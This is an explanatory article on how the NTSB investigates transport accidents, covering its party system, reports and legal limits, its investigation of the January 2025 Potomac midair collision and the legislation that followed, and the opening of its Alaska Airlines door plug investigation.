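# How the NTSB investigates accidents, and how aviation, rail, nuclear power, medicine and AI have adapted its method

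## How the NTSB investigates an accident

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US government agency that works out why transport accidents happen and recommends changes to prevent more of them. It covers every civil aviation accident in the United States and the more serious accidents on railroads, highways, waterways and pipelines. It produces a public file of facts, a formal statement of what caused the accident (the probable cause), and recommendations. It cannot write safety rules, fine a company or prosecute anyone, and recipients are free to refuse its recommendations. People in nuclear power, medicine, cybersecurity and AI have borrowed parts of its method or argued for borrowing them.

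Federal accident investigation is older than the NTSB. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, in 1926 Congress made the Department of Commerce responsible for finding the causes of air crashes, and in 1940 it moved that responsibility to the Civil Aeronautics Board. In 1967 Congress gathered the transport agencies into a new Department of Transportation (DOT) and placed the NTSB inside it.

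That arrangement lasted seven years. The DOT writes and enforces safety rules through agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which also runs air traffic control. Investigators may well find that a rule was too weak or that an inspector missed something, and if they worked inside the DOT, they would be reporting on colleagues. Congress decided that the work needed an agency "totally separate and independent" from any other, and in 1974 it passed the Independent Safety Board Act, which took the NTSB out of the department. The act also gave the NTSB the power to judge how well other government agencies were doing their safety work.

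A five-member Board heads the agency. The president nominates members for five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them. One seat was vacant at the time of the 2025 annual report. Career staff investigate accidents and draft the reports, which the members vote on in major cases.

### What it must investigate, and with how many people

The law requires the NTSB to investigate some accidents, or have them investigated, and lets it choose which others to investigate. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists both kinds by mode, the agency's word for a kind of transport. In the table, "selected" means that the NTSB chooses which accidents to investigate.

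| Mode | Accidents covered |
|---|---|
| Aviation | All US civil aviation accidents, and some involving government aircraft |
| Railroad | Accidents to passenger trains; freight accidents with deaths or significant property damage |
| Marine | Major casualties, and any accident between a public and a nonpublic vessel |
| Pipeline | Accidents with deaths, substantial property damage or significant environmental damage |
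| Highway | Selected crashes, including some at railroad crossings |
| Hazardous materials | Selected releases, in any mode |
| Any mode | Selected accidents that are catastrophic or that show a recurring problem, including some commercial space mishaps |

An airplane accident is roughly an event that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial damage. Anything less serious is an incident, which the NTSB's *Media Resources* page defines as an occurrence that "affects or could affect the safety of operations". The NTSB also investigates some incidents.

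The NTSB does this work with a small staff. It had 416 employees on September 30, 2025, down from a high of 445 the year before, and an annual budget of $145 million. For 2027 it has requested the same amount plus $42 million to move its headquarters. Each year it takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases and assists in about 450 foreign ones. The staff is too small to meet all of the agency's obligations, and the 2025 annual report has an appendix of about twenty pages listing pipeline and rail investigations that the agency did not complete.

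Most cases are investigated much less extensively than the famous ones. In 2025 the NTSB issued 1,436 investigation reports. The Board members voted on 18 of them, and office directors approved the other 1,418 under delegated authority. Investigators travelled to 242 domestic accidents. In a minor case, an investigator may close the file after reading the records, without visiting the site. The procedure described below is for major accidents, and it is usually what people outside transport have in mind when they call for "an NTSB" in their own field.

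### The first days

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* (2002), a staff guide to investigating major air accidents, gives the fullest public description of the early stages. The manual is dated and includes instructions for testing pagers, but the agency's 2024 guidance to companies describes broadly the same sequence.

When a call reaches the agency's operations centre, the head of the aviation office consults the Chairman or senior managers and decides whether to send a go team. The team's specialists are on call for major accidents and should be able to reach the airport within about two hours of the call. An investigator from the nearest regional office goes ahead of them to take charge of the scene.

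The investigator-in-charge, a senior career employee, controls all investigative work at the site. A Board member usually travels with the team as its public spokesperson, which frees the investigator-in-charge from most of the press work.

Before the main work on the wreckage starts, everyone meets, usually in a hotel. The investigator-in-charge asks reporters and attorneys to leave, explains the rules, and assigns people to specialist groups. An NTSB specialist chairs each group, and the other members come mostly from the companies, unions and agencies involved. For an air accident, the groups may cover operations, structures, engines, aircraft systems, air traffic control, weather, maintenance records, human performance and survival factors (how people got out, or why they did not). A rail accident has groups for track and signals. A large air investigation can involve more than 100 technical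 specialists.

Each group keeps one official set of field notes. At the end of the work on site, every member signs them, and anyone who disagrees with a passage must explain why in writing. The NTSB takes silence as agreement. The signed notes record what everyone saw while the wreckage is still in front of them and before anyone knows which facts will prove costly.

An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which logs measurements such as speed and altitude, and a cockpit voice recorder. The team sends both to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington, where separate groups work on them. If the recorders are under water, the search is urgent because each one's locator beacon runs on a battery. The battery lasted about 30 days when the manual was written, though under later standards it should last 90. Airlines have asked to read out the data themselves and transmit it to save time, but a pilots'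 union objected, and the NTSB did not add the idea to its rules.

Nobody may touch the wreckage without the investigator-in-charge's permission. The NTSB keeps the parts it wants to examine and returns the rest in exchange for a signed form. Its manual advises staff to store wreckage when in doubt, in case a question comes up later. Groups interview crew, controllers, mechanics and witnesses, and may meet again months later for an engine teardown or a flight simulation.

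Every evening the groups report to a progress meeting, where they may discuss only the facts, not the cause. The chair turns away any question about what a fact implies. The work on site typically lasts four to ten days, according to the NTSB's guidance for companies, *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024).

### The party system

The NTSB has about 400 employees, too few to include an expert on every engine, signal and brake valve, so it uses a party system. It designates outside organizations as parties to an investigation, and they supply technical staff who work under its direction. The usual parties are the operator, the manufacturers of the vehicle and its engines, the unions, and whoever runs the airport, port or track.

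Under the federal rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, a party to an investigation must have been involved in the accident through its people, products or activities, and must be able to send qualified technical staff. Only the FAA has a right to take part, and only in aviation cases; the NTSB can withdraw party status from anyone else. As far as practicable, party representatives should not have been directly involved in the accident. They sign a statement accepting the NTSB's direction and agreeing that their organization will withhold nothing relevant from the agency.

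A representative may not hold a legal position or represent claimants or insurers. This follows from the purpose of NTSB investigations, which federal regulations, as republished by CustomsMobile, describe as "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties" that do not decide anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. A lawyer or an insurer's agent has a client with money at stake in those questions, so their presence would give an engineer good reason to answer guardedly.

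A company that joins an investigation as a party mainly gains early knowledge of the facts. It can share them with employees who need them to fix a hazard, provided that it tells the investigator-in-charge about a planned fix before making it. A party also has duties that an outsider does not. If it reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must report the review and hand over the findings. When the NTSB was revising these rules, United Airlines asked that a neutral third party, such as a federal judge, hold a hearing before the agency could expel a party. The agency declined in the final rules, *Investigation Procedures* (2017), reasoning that expulsion is a rare last resort and takes away nothing that a party owns.

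The parties help establish the facts, but according to the NTSB's page *The Party System*, they take no part in the analysis or the writing of the final report. Each group chairman writes a factual report, which the party members check for accuracy. The reasoning for this limit seems sound as far as it goes. The manufacturer's engineer knows most about a factual question such as whether a bolt was in place, and the airline's engineer, who works in the same group, has a strong incentive to catch a false answer. But their interests conflict over what caused the accident, and their expertise no longer makes up for that. Families' groups have called even the fact-finding role a conflict of interest, which the NTSB denies.

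### From field notes to a public file

The NTSB normally publishes a preliminary report about a month after the accident, with a few pages of facts but no analysis or cause. In the long phase that follows, laboratories test parts and the investigative groups work on unresolved questions.

Each group chairman turns the field notes into a factual report, which will become public, and also writes an analysis report on what the facts mean and how they bear on the cause. Under the NTSB's manual, the analysis report is internal, so the parties never see it and it does not go into the public file. The method depends heavily on keeping the two reports separate. Rival parties can agree on the factual report because it contains no argument, and the staff can argue freely in an analysis that no party will read.

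The public file on an investigation, called the docket, contains the factual reports, photographs, relevant correspondence from the parties and, in an air accident, the relevant parts of the cockpit voice transcript. The NTSB never releases the cockpit audio. It opens the docket once most of the factual reports are ready, often long before it reaches any conclusions, so that outsiders can check those conclusions against the evidence.

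In some cases the Board also holds an investigative hearing to gather more facts in public, under oath. According to the manual, this typically happens four to eight months after the accident. NTSB specialists question each witness first, the parties follow in turn, and the presiding panel goes last. The docket opens on the first morning. Hearings are uncommon. The aviation office held only one in 2025.

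Before the analysis is final, the parties can comment twice. At a technical review, they go through the factual reports and may suggest further lines of inquiry. They then have 30 days to submit their own proposed findings, probable cause and recommendations in writing. They must send copies to the other parties, and the submissions go into the public docket. If a manufacturer argues that the pilots were at fault, for example, the pilots' union can read its argument.

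### Findings, cause and vote

Staff now write the draft report, which relies mainly on four terms. An invented case shows how they relate. A cargo airplane lands too fast on a wet runway, runs off the end and hits a fence.

- A *finding* is a numbered conclusion. The report might have four: the pilots were qualified and rested; the brakes worked normally; the airplane crossed the start of the runway 20 knots too fast; the airline did not teach its crews at what speed to give up a landing and try again.
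- The *probable cause* is the formal statement of what caused the accident: the captain's decision to continue a landing at a speed too high for a wet runway.
- A *contributing factor* is a condition that helped to bring the accident about: the gap in the airline's training.
- A *safety recommendation* is a formal request to a named body: that the FAA require cargo airlines to teach crews a speed above which they must abandon the landing.

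Two of those four findings rule something out. The staff manual calls for a conclusion on every issue the report analyses, including issues that turned out to have played no part, so readers can see that the investigators considered the brakes and why they ruled them out. The probable cause is the captain's error, but the recommendation goes to the regulator because the captain's decision is in the past, while the training can still be changed for every crew.

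Senior staff review the draft, and the Board members receive it at least two weeks before they meet. At the public meeting, investigators present the case and answer the members' questions. Parties and relatives may watch but may not address the Board. The members can amend the draft, send it back for more work, or adopt it. They vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations, which are staff proposals until then. A member who disagrees can attach a written dissent.

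According to the NTSB, the Board usually votes 12 to 18 months after the accident. *The Investigative Process*, the agency's public outline of the stages, gives a looser target of 12 to 24 months for investigations in general. The full text appears some weeks after the vote. A party or anyone else with a direct interest can then petition the Board to reconsider, but must bring new facts or show that the analysis was wrong. Where staffing allows, someone who did not work on the original investigation drafts the reply.

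### Recommendations and follow-up

The NTSB can issue a recommendation at any point, without waiting for the final report. It marks a recommendation as urgent when immediate action is needed to avoid an imminent loss of life in a similar accident. Of the 131 recommendations it issued in 2025, 14 were urgent. The NTSB addresses its recommendations to whoever can make the change, including regulators, manufacturers, operators, states and trade associations.

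Recipients of NTSB recommendations do not have to comply, but the Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days. Staff track each recommendation until the agency closes it as acceptable or unacceptable. By the NTSB's own count, recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. Sometimes a company sees where an investigation is heading and makes changes without a recommendation. The agency calls these changes safety actions and counted 356 in 2025.

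The NTSB does not assess whether a recommendation is worth its cost. The American Trucking Associations asked it to, arguing that regulators must show a rule passes a cost-benefit test before they can make it, so a recommendation that fails the test will never become a rule. The NTSB answered that its recommendations are often broad, that costs depend on the rule an agency later writes, and that estimating them would delay urgent advice. This division of labour is fair, but it leaves others to deal with cost, which is the hardest objection to many recommendations.

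### The legal supports

The NTSB cannot punish anyone, but federal law lets it take evidence under oath and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over records. Its General Counsel issues subpoenas on the Chairman's behalf. The 2002 manual advises restraint, and reserves sworn testimony outside hearings for cases such as conflicting evidence or a reluctant witness. NTSB employees may also examine and test any civil aircraft, vehicle, train or pipeline component involved in an accident.

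Other agencies often want the same evidence as the NTSB. Except in major marine casualties, the NTSB's investigation has priority over those of other federal agencies, and the NTSB alone determines the probable cause. But this priority has limits. In 2014 the NTSB proposed a rule that would have given it exclusive authority over when and how anyone tested the evidence. The DOT objected that priority did not mean exclusive control and that its own agencies might need to act quickly on a hazard. The final rule returned closer to the wording of the statute. The FAA may therefore collect information directly from an airline during an NTSB investigation, and may pursue enforcement, but it must share what it learns and not interfere with the investigation.

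During an investigation, only the NTSB speaks publicly about it. As a rule of thumb, the NTSB tells companies that they can generally still say anything they could have said the day before the accident. An airline may give the date of an airplane's last major inspection, for example, but it may not announce that the airplane had no maintenance problems relevant to the crash, because that judgment is not the airline's to make. The restriction also stops parties from publicly blaming each other while their engineers are supposed to be working together.

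Almost any fatal crash leads to lawsuits. Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars anyone from using any part of a Board report on an accident as evidence in a civil suit for damages arising from it. If the Board's finding of probable cause could decide who pays, every party would have a far stronger reason to fight over its wording, and the Board would in effect be holding a preliminary trial on liability.

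The ban applies to the "Board accident report". The NTSB's definitions, in the eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* (the government's online edition of federal rules, current to July 2026), describe this as the document containing the Board's determinations, including the probable cause. A "factual accident report" is a separate document, and no statute keeps it out of court. In a major investigation, this category includes the group chairmen's factual reports. A plaintiff's lawyer can therefore build a case on the measurements, records and test results in the docket, and hire an expert to interpret them in place of the Board.

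In court, it matters which NTSB document a lawyer cites. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, a federal court in Washington State struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. One side had argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation is admissible, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

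The NTSB does not investigate criminal acts. If the authorities determine that a disaster was a crime, the FBI or the local police take the lead, though the NTSB may keep working as needed to establish the probable cause, deal with safety problems and help the police. The FBI sometimes lends evidence-recovery teams to ordinary accident investigations, so its presence at a crash site does not by itself indicate a crime.

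### The international standard

Much of the NTSB's approach to aviation accidents has counterparts in other countries. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation sets standards for notifying, investigating and reporting accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex, whose stated aim is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. The country where an accident happens is responsible for the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed or built, and the country where its operator is based, may each send an accredited representative, with technical advisers from the companies concerned.

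The NTSB fills that role for the United States, so it takes part in the investigation when, for example, a Boeing crashes abroad. This explains its foreign cases, which number about 450 a year. Its own major air reports follow the Annex 13 outline, and foreign countries that took part in an investigation get 60 days to comment on the draft. American practice is more open than most. In its 2002 manual, the NTSB tells staff to explain its daily press briefings to foreign representatives, and asks staff working abroad to be patient with investigations that run differently.

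## The 2025 midair collision near Washington

At 8:48 p.m. on January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet arriving from Wichita, Kansas, collided over the Potomac River half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died, 64 of them on the airplane, in the deadliest US air accident since 2001. The NTSB held a three-day hearing and published more than 19,000 pages of evidence. Its report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), which the Board adopted on January 27 of that year, contains 74 findings and 50 recommendations.

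### What the recorders showed

The helicopter was flying south along the river on Route 4, a charted helicopter path. The flight was the pilot's annual evaluation with night vision goggles, and an instructor pilot was working the radio. The airplane was approaching runway 1 from the south. About five minutes before the collision, the tower controller asked its crew to switch to runway 33, because he needed larger gaps between arrivals for other airplanes to take off. The captain was reluctant at first, then agreed. The approach to runway 33 passes directly over Route 4.

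Investigators reconstructed what followed from the recorders on both aircraft, the tower's audio and radar.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter about a jet circling to runway 33. The helicopter's recording lacks the word "circling". The instructor reports the traffic in sight and asks to stay clear of it visually. |
| 26 | A conflict alert sounds in the tower. |
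| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight. |
| 19 | The airplane's collision-warning system announces "Traffic. Traffic." |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet. One of its pilots presses the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocks the words "pass behind". |
| 15 | The instructor again reports an aircraft in sight. |
| 1 | The airplane's pilots pull back on the controls. |

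Separate NTSB groups transcribed the two cockpit recordings. Comparing the helicopter's recording with the tower's audio showed that the helicopter crew had missed a crucial word or phrase in two of the controller's calls. Anyone with only the tower's audio would have concluded that the crew heard a clear instruction and ignored it.

At the first call, the airplane was 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five sets of lights approaching in the dark. The NTSB concluded that the instructor probably picked out the wrong one. It also thought he was likely in the habit of answering such calls before he had found the traffic. The evidence for the habit is weaker. Another Army instructor admitted to doing this, and the instructor in the collision had replied very quickly.

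### From evidence to recommendation

The aircraft collided about 278 feet above sea level, although Route 4 had a ceiling of 200 feet. The cockpit recording suggests that the helicopter crew were trying to keep to that limit. Two and a half minutes before the collision, the instructor told the pilot to come down from 300 feet, and the pilot answered, "go down two hundred."

A barometric altimeter calculates height from air pressure, and the standards allow each part of the system a small error. The NTSB found that the permitted errors on this helicopter probably added up to about 100 feet, so the crew would have read roughly 180 feet and believed they were under the ceiling. Helicopters regularly flew above the routes' ceilings, and neither the FAA nor the Army had noticed that the ceilings were too low for the accuracy of the instruments. The NTSB recommended that the Army put the total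 possible error in its manuals, and that the FAA change its design rules so that helicopter routes stay vertically clear of approach and departure paths.

Most of the Army pilots interviewed wrongly believed that staying at or below Route 4's published altitude kept them clear of airliners. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or removing that stretch of the route, and they raised the idea again in later years. Members of the group recalled getting no explanation of why their superiors had not adopted it. The group also proposed marking "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused, saying the term applied to movement on the ground. An FAA order required annual reviews of helicopter charts, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone was doing them at this airport. It recommended that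 the FAA make sure they happen nationwide.

The FAA also held data on earlier close calls. Between 2011 and 2023, staff filed 520 reports about all kinds of safety concerns at the airport through a program that lets controllers report problems without fear of punishment. Airliners' warning systems and radar data also recorded close encounters. But the FAA had no standard measure of how close was too close, and helicopter operators usually didn't learn that their aircraft had set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit. One operator changed its procedures once it found out. The Army brigade's safety manager knew of no reports from its pilots of near misses with other aircraft. The NTSB asked the FAA to define a close encounter, keep a public database of them, and promptly tell everyone involved.

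In the tower, one controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters. A controller told investigators of feeling "overwhelmed", according to KTVZ, an Oregon television station. The NTSB found that the tower had enough staff to split the two jobs, but the supervisor had not done so. Until 2023 the tower had required supervisors to log when and why they combined the jobs. The NTSB concluded that dropping this rule made supervisors less likely to weigh the risk, and it recommended a logging rule for every tower. This is probably the weakest of its arguments, since nobody can show that having to log the decision would have changed it that night, but following the rule would take little effort.

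The controller received an automatic warning 26 seconds before the collision and responded about six seconds later. The delay is easier to understand given how often the alarm went off. In the half hour before the accident, it could be heard in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. Research that the NTSB cites put the share of false or useless alerts at 81–87%. The system also gave the same alert for every conflict, however severe, and the NTSB asked the FAA to change that.

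### The limits of "see and avoid"

All of this mattered because the airport relied on pilots to keep aircraft apart by sight. Under visual separation, a pilot who reports another aircraft in sight becomes responsible for avoiding it, and no minimum distance applies. Without visual separation, the controller would have had to keep the two aircraft 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. Always keeping aircraft that far apart would have meant holding helicopters back and having airliners break off their landings and try again, so controllers approved visual separation as early as they could.

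The NTSB drew on earlier research to explain why this was a poor safeguard. Airplane pilots spend only about a third of their time looking outside. An aircraft on a collision course is also harder to notice because it stays in the same place in the windscreen, and peripheral vision is much better at detecting movement. In one model built from flight tests, when two aircraft are closing at 120 knots in daylight, the chance that a pilot spots the other one does not reach 85% until 12 seconds before impact. Over the Potomac, the aircraft were closing at about 200 knots at night, and the helicopter was hard to distinguish from the city lights behind it for most of the final half minute.

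In a statement attached to the report, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy counted 210 midair collisions, near collisions and similar events that the agency had investigated in two decades. It had raised concerns about "see and avoid" in 45% of them. The agency has argued for years that telling pilots to look harder does not solve the problem, and it wants equipment that shows them where to look.

Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) Out transmits an aircraft's position about once a second, and ADS-B In receives these transmissions and shows nearby traffic to the pilots. The FAA requires ADS-B Out in busy airspace but not ADS-B In. In a simulation of the accident, the NTSB (2026) found that a system using ADS-B In would have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision, and again at 35 seconds, giving the direction and distance of the traffic. The system they had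 warned them only once, 19 seconds before the collision.

### Can an accident like this have a probable cause?

The staff's draft had 48 recommendations, KTVZ reported, and the Board adopted 50. The Board's statement of probable cause runs to about 200 words, excluding the contributing factors. It begins with the FAA's "placement of a helicopter route in close proximity to a runway approach path" and the agency's failures to review the routes and act on recommendations. It then lists the air traffic system's "overreliance on visual separation in order to promote efficient traffic flow". The other causes are the helicopter crew's ineffective visual separation, the tower team's loss of awareness under a high workload, and the Army's failure to make sure pilots knew about altimeter error. The five contributing factors include the limits of the warning systems, the airport's arrival rate and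 poor sharing of data.

Writers on systems safety have long objected to singling out one cause of an accident. The British psychologist James Reason pictured an organization's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. Some holes are errors by pilots or controllers, and others are "latent conditions", weaknesses that designers and managers left years earlier. An accident happens when the holes line up. On this view, the last person's mistake explains little, because the other defences were there to catch it.

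Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, goes further. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Legislators, regulators, managers and crews each constrain the level below them, get feedback from it, and act on a mental picture of what is happening there. An accident can happen when the constraints are too weak or the picture is wrong, even if every part works as designed. In CAST, the investigation method Leveson built on this model, an investigator maps the whole control structure and asks what each level was responsible for, what it did, and why that made sense at the time. CAST does not name a probable cause. Leveson objects that picking one is arbitrary, because it depends on where the investigator stops looking, and that people tend to fix the named cause and leave the rest alone.

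The collision gives some support to Leveson's model over Reason's. Reason's slices of cheese suggest separate defences that happen to fail together, but here the need to keep traffic moving weakened several defences at once. Because of that need, controllers sent the airplane to runway 33 and routinely used visual separation, and the controller's workload increased. A tower manager told the hearing that controllers would "just make it work".

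Homendy replies in the same statement that the NTSB already thinks this way. She quotes both Reason and Leveson and describes human error in a complex system as a consequence, not a cause. Her reply is a good one for this accident. The first sentence of the probable cause places fault with the system, the helicopter crew's failure appears only after the FAA's failures, and most of the findings concern routes, data, equipment and management.

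The line between a cause and a contributing factor is harder to see. The NTSB included the FAA's failure to act on recommendations about collision risk at this airport in the probable cause, but listed the FAA's failure to carry out earlier NTSB recommendations, including one on ADS-B In, as a contributing factor. Similarly, it called the Army's failure to tell pilots about altimeter error a cause, but the Army's lack of a working safety management system, which might have caught the error, a contributing factor. The ranking seems to be a judgment about emphasis, which is roughly what Leveson objects to.

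The probable cause statement also does not mention Congress, and none of the 50 recommendations is addressed to it. Todd Inman, the Board member who had been at the scene, pointed out in a separate statement that Congress told the FAA in 2012 to write rules on ADS-B In and repealed the requirement in 2018. Congress also put into law the military's exemption from broadcasting its position, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). An investigator using CAST would place Congress above the FAA in the diagram and would have to ask why it took these actions.

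### The ROTOR and ALERT Acts

Congress took up the case anyway and argued mostly about ADS-B In. The Senate's bill, the ROTOR Act, would directly require it on aircraft that must already have ADS-B Out, and would let the FAA exempt only "sensitive government missions" from broadcasting. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, and the Pentagon then endorsed it in December 2025. Days before the House vote, the Pentagon reversed its position, citing costs and security risks. The House voted 264 to 133 for the bill in February 2026, under a fast-track procedure that needs a two-thirds majority. According to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*, the bill fell one vote short.

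The House had its own bill, the ALERT Act, which covers more of the NTSB's recommendations but leaves the equipment standards to the FAA. Homendy, Graham and colleagues (2026) wrote to the House committees that the NTSB could not support the first version, largely because it did not require ADS-B In. The House's amended version set a deadline of December 31, 2031, for certain aircraft to carry collision-mitigation equipment, and allowed portable receivers as one way to comply. The NTSB then said that the bill addressed its recommendations, as AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act* reported, but the main pilots' union still would not support it without a full ADS-B In system for commercial aircraft. The victims' families also objected, arguing that the bill relied on technology not yet on the market. The House passed the bill in April by 396 to 10.

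Inman wanted the technology but also doubted that it could be installed quickly. He warned that older regional jets would be hard to refit and that ADS-B signals can be jammed or faked. He cited automatic train braking, which Congress ordered in 2008 and railroads finished installing only in 2020. He thought the FAA should fix its organizational problems first. The NTSB likewise put the route and the FAA's inaction ahead of the missing equipment.

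In October 2026 the Army released its own investigation, which it had finished in May. It too recommended ADS-B In for flights over dense cities. Senator Ted Cruz, who wrote the ROTOR Act, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that 67 people would have lived if the Army aircraft had carried both ADS-B In and ADS-B Out. The NTSB was more cautious. It found that the helicopter's failure to broadcast did not contribute to the accident, because radar was tracking it anyway and the airliner had no ADS-B In to receive the signal. It found only that the airliner's crew could have acted earlier with ADS-B In.

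On November 17, 2026, Cruz and Senator Maria Cantwell announced a deal with the House to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft. Negotiators had not yet agreed on the military provisions, according to Funk (2026), *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk crash*, though Cruz expected Congress to pass a bill by the end of the year. The military provisions were still unsettled in early December. The Army had planned to restart training flights near the airport that month but postponed them after lawmakers and the NTSB objected, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends, it will have to start again in 2027.

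### What the adoption rate measures

The NTSB's 82% adoption rate for closed recommendations is high for an agency that cannot force anyone to follow them. The rate is fair evidence that recipients take the NTSB's advice seriously, but it is a much weaker measure of safety.

Route 4 shows one reason. On March 11, 2025, the NTSB urgently recommended that the FAA ban helicopters from the dangerous stretch whenever runway 33 was in use for landings. Three days later the FAA removed that stretch from the charts, and the NTSB closed the recommendation, recording that the FAA had done more than it was asked. The case counts as a success, but the FAA had already restricted the airspace right after the crash, so the recommendation may not have changed anything.

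The rate also gives every recommendation the same weight, so adding a line to a tower's logbook counts as much as refitting an airliner fleet. Refusals may well be more common among the expensive ones. In her statement, Homendy reviewed the two deadliest US airline accidents of the preceding 25 years, apart from this one and the September 11 attacks. They had led to 40 recommendations. The NTSB closed 13 of these, all sent to the FAA, as unacceptable, which is about a third, compared with 18% overall. The FAA had also declined to adopt ADS-B In, and the NTSB lists that refusal among the contributing factors in this accident.

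Flying became much safer over the decades while the NTSB was making recommendations, and Homendy credits the habit of looking beyond individual error. That is plausible, but engines, navigation and training also improved over the same period, and the rate at which the NTSB's recommendations are adopted doesn't separate their effects from those of the other improvements.

### The Board's members and its independence

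In May 2025, while the investigation was under way, the Trump administration fired Alvin Brown, a Democrat and the Board's vice chair. Experts could not remember a previous firing from the NTSB, according to AP's *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026). The White House said the firing was lawful and based on performance. Brown sued. In February 2026 the Senate filled the seat with John DeLeeuw, a pilot and former safety manager at American Airlines.

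On March 6, 2026, five weeks after the final vote, the administration fired Inman, a Republican. The White House cited reports of drinking on the job, harassment of staff, misuse of resources and missed meetings. Inman denied all of it and called the firing "a political hit job", according to FlightGlobal's *Firing of NTSB member Todd Inman comes amid battle in Washington*. By law, no more than three of the five members may come from one party, but that rule does not protect individual members from being fired. Michael Graham then announced his retirement, which would leave the board with three members unless a new one arrived by October 2, according to Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*.

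There is no sign that the removals changed this report. Eight months after Brown was fired, the Board listed the FAA's failures first in the probable cause and named the Army's as well, and career staff had done the analysis. The removals could still affect later cases. The NTSB has been independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, since 1974, but the FAA and the Army both answer to the president. If the president can also dismiss Board members at will, they have a reason to be careful in what they say about either agency. The Board has only three members, so two votes are enough to decide a probable cause.

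The FAA was a more immediate obstacle during the investigation. The NTSB reported that the FAA repeatedly failed to hand over information, even after agreeing to do so. One FAA safety specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final. At the hearing, FAA managers had to sit apart from their subordinates because of concern that the managers' presence was influencing the employees' answers. The FAA is also the only party the NTSB cannot expel for withholding evidence.

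## The Boeing door plug and the companies' part in an investigation

The NTSB could not expel the FAA from the Potomac investigation, but it has more power over companies. In 2024 it used some of that power against Boeing while investigating the door plug accident, which began in Boeing's factory.

On January 5 of that year, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a panel blew out of the left side of the cabin at about 14,800 feet. The panel, known as a door plug, fills an opening where some versions of the Boeing 737-9 have an emergency exit. The loss of pressure threw open the cockpit door and pulled the shirt off a 15-year-old boy. The two seats nearest the hole were empty. The pilots landed about 14 minutes later, and eight of the 177 people aboard had minor injuries. The airplane had left the factory about three months earlier.

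### Four missing bolts

Twelve fittings along a door plug's edges press against pads on the frame and keep it from moving straight outward. To come out, the plug must first slide up until the fittings clear the pads, which four bolts are meant to prevent. The plug was found in a Portland neighborhood two days after the accident, but the bolts were never found.

The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concludes from the state of the bolt holes that the bolts did not break or tear loose in flight. A bolt that failed while holding the plug would have dented the metal or scraped the paint around its hole, and the laboratory found no such marks. One hole had stretched, but only because the part around it bent as the plug swung out.

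It was less obvious how an unbolted plug had stayed in place for 154 flights. When investigators took the bolts out of the matching plug on the right side, it stayed in place, and two people had to pull with more than 150 pounds of force to lift it. Boeing's engineers supplied much of the answer. Using data from the airplane's last nine flights, they estimated that bumps had at times cut the plug's effective weight from 63 pounds to about 25. The NTSB concluded that ordinary flying had moved the plug upward a fraction of an inch at a time. Parallel lines of dirt and petroleum jelly near the seal supported that conclusion.

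Boeing also calculated that either of the two lower bolts would have held the plug by itself, as would the two upper bolts together. This result was unfavorable to Boeing because it meant that at least three of the four bolts must have been missing.

### Work without a record

Faint washer marks around the upper holes show that bolts had once been there. Records from Boeing's supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, indicate that the fuselage left Kansas with the plug fully bolted. It reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, on August 31, 2023, and the next day workers found five bad rivets in the frame beside the plug. Spirit was responsible for fixing them. On September 6 a Spirit contractor recorded replacing the rivets, but Boeing's inspectors found that someone had painted over them instead. Spirit later said the mechanic had confused the airplane with another.

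To replace the rivets, workers had to remove all four bolts and open the plug. Only Boeing's door team was allowed to do this, and it was seldom needed. Boeing also required a removal record, a computer entry that lists the steps for restoring what was taken apart and the inspections that must follow. On the evening of September 17, someone wrote in the factory's problem-tracking system that any removal needed a record first. By the next morning, the plug had been opened without one. The door team member who usually did the job was on leave.

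Someone closed the plug on the evening of September 19, when nobody from the door team was on shift. At about 6:39 p.m. a worker sent colleagues a photograph of the area in a text exchange about refitting the cabin interior. It shows three of the four bolt positions, all empty. The next day, when wall panels already covered the plug, an inspector checked that the paperwork for the rivets was complete and signed off the job without looking at the airplane.

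A removal record would have triggered an inspection of the plug, and the NTSB could probably also have learned from it who did the work. Dozens of Boeing and Spirit staff gave statements, and none said they knew who had opened or closed the plug. Boeing kept factory security video for only 30 days, and the accident happened more than three months after the work, so investigators had to rely on text messages, emails, timecards and badge logs. They narrowed the closing of the plug to a period of about an hour and a half, but they never found out who closed it.

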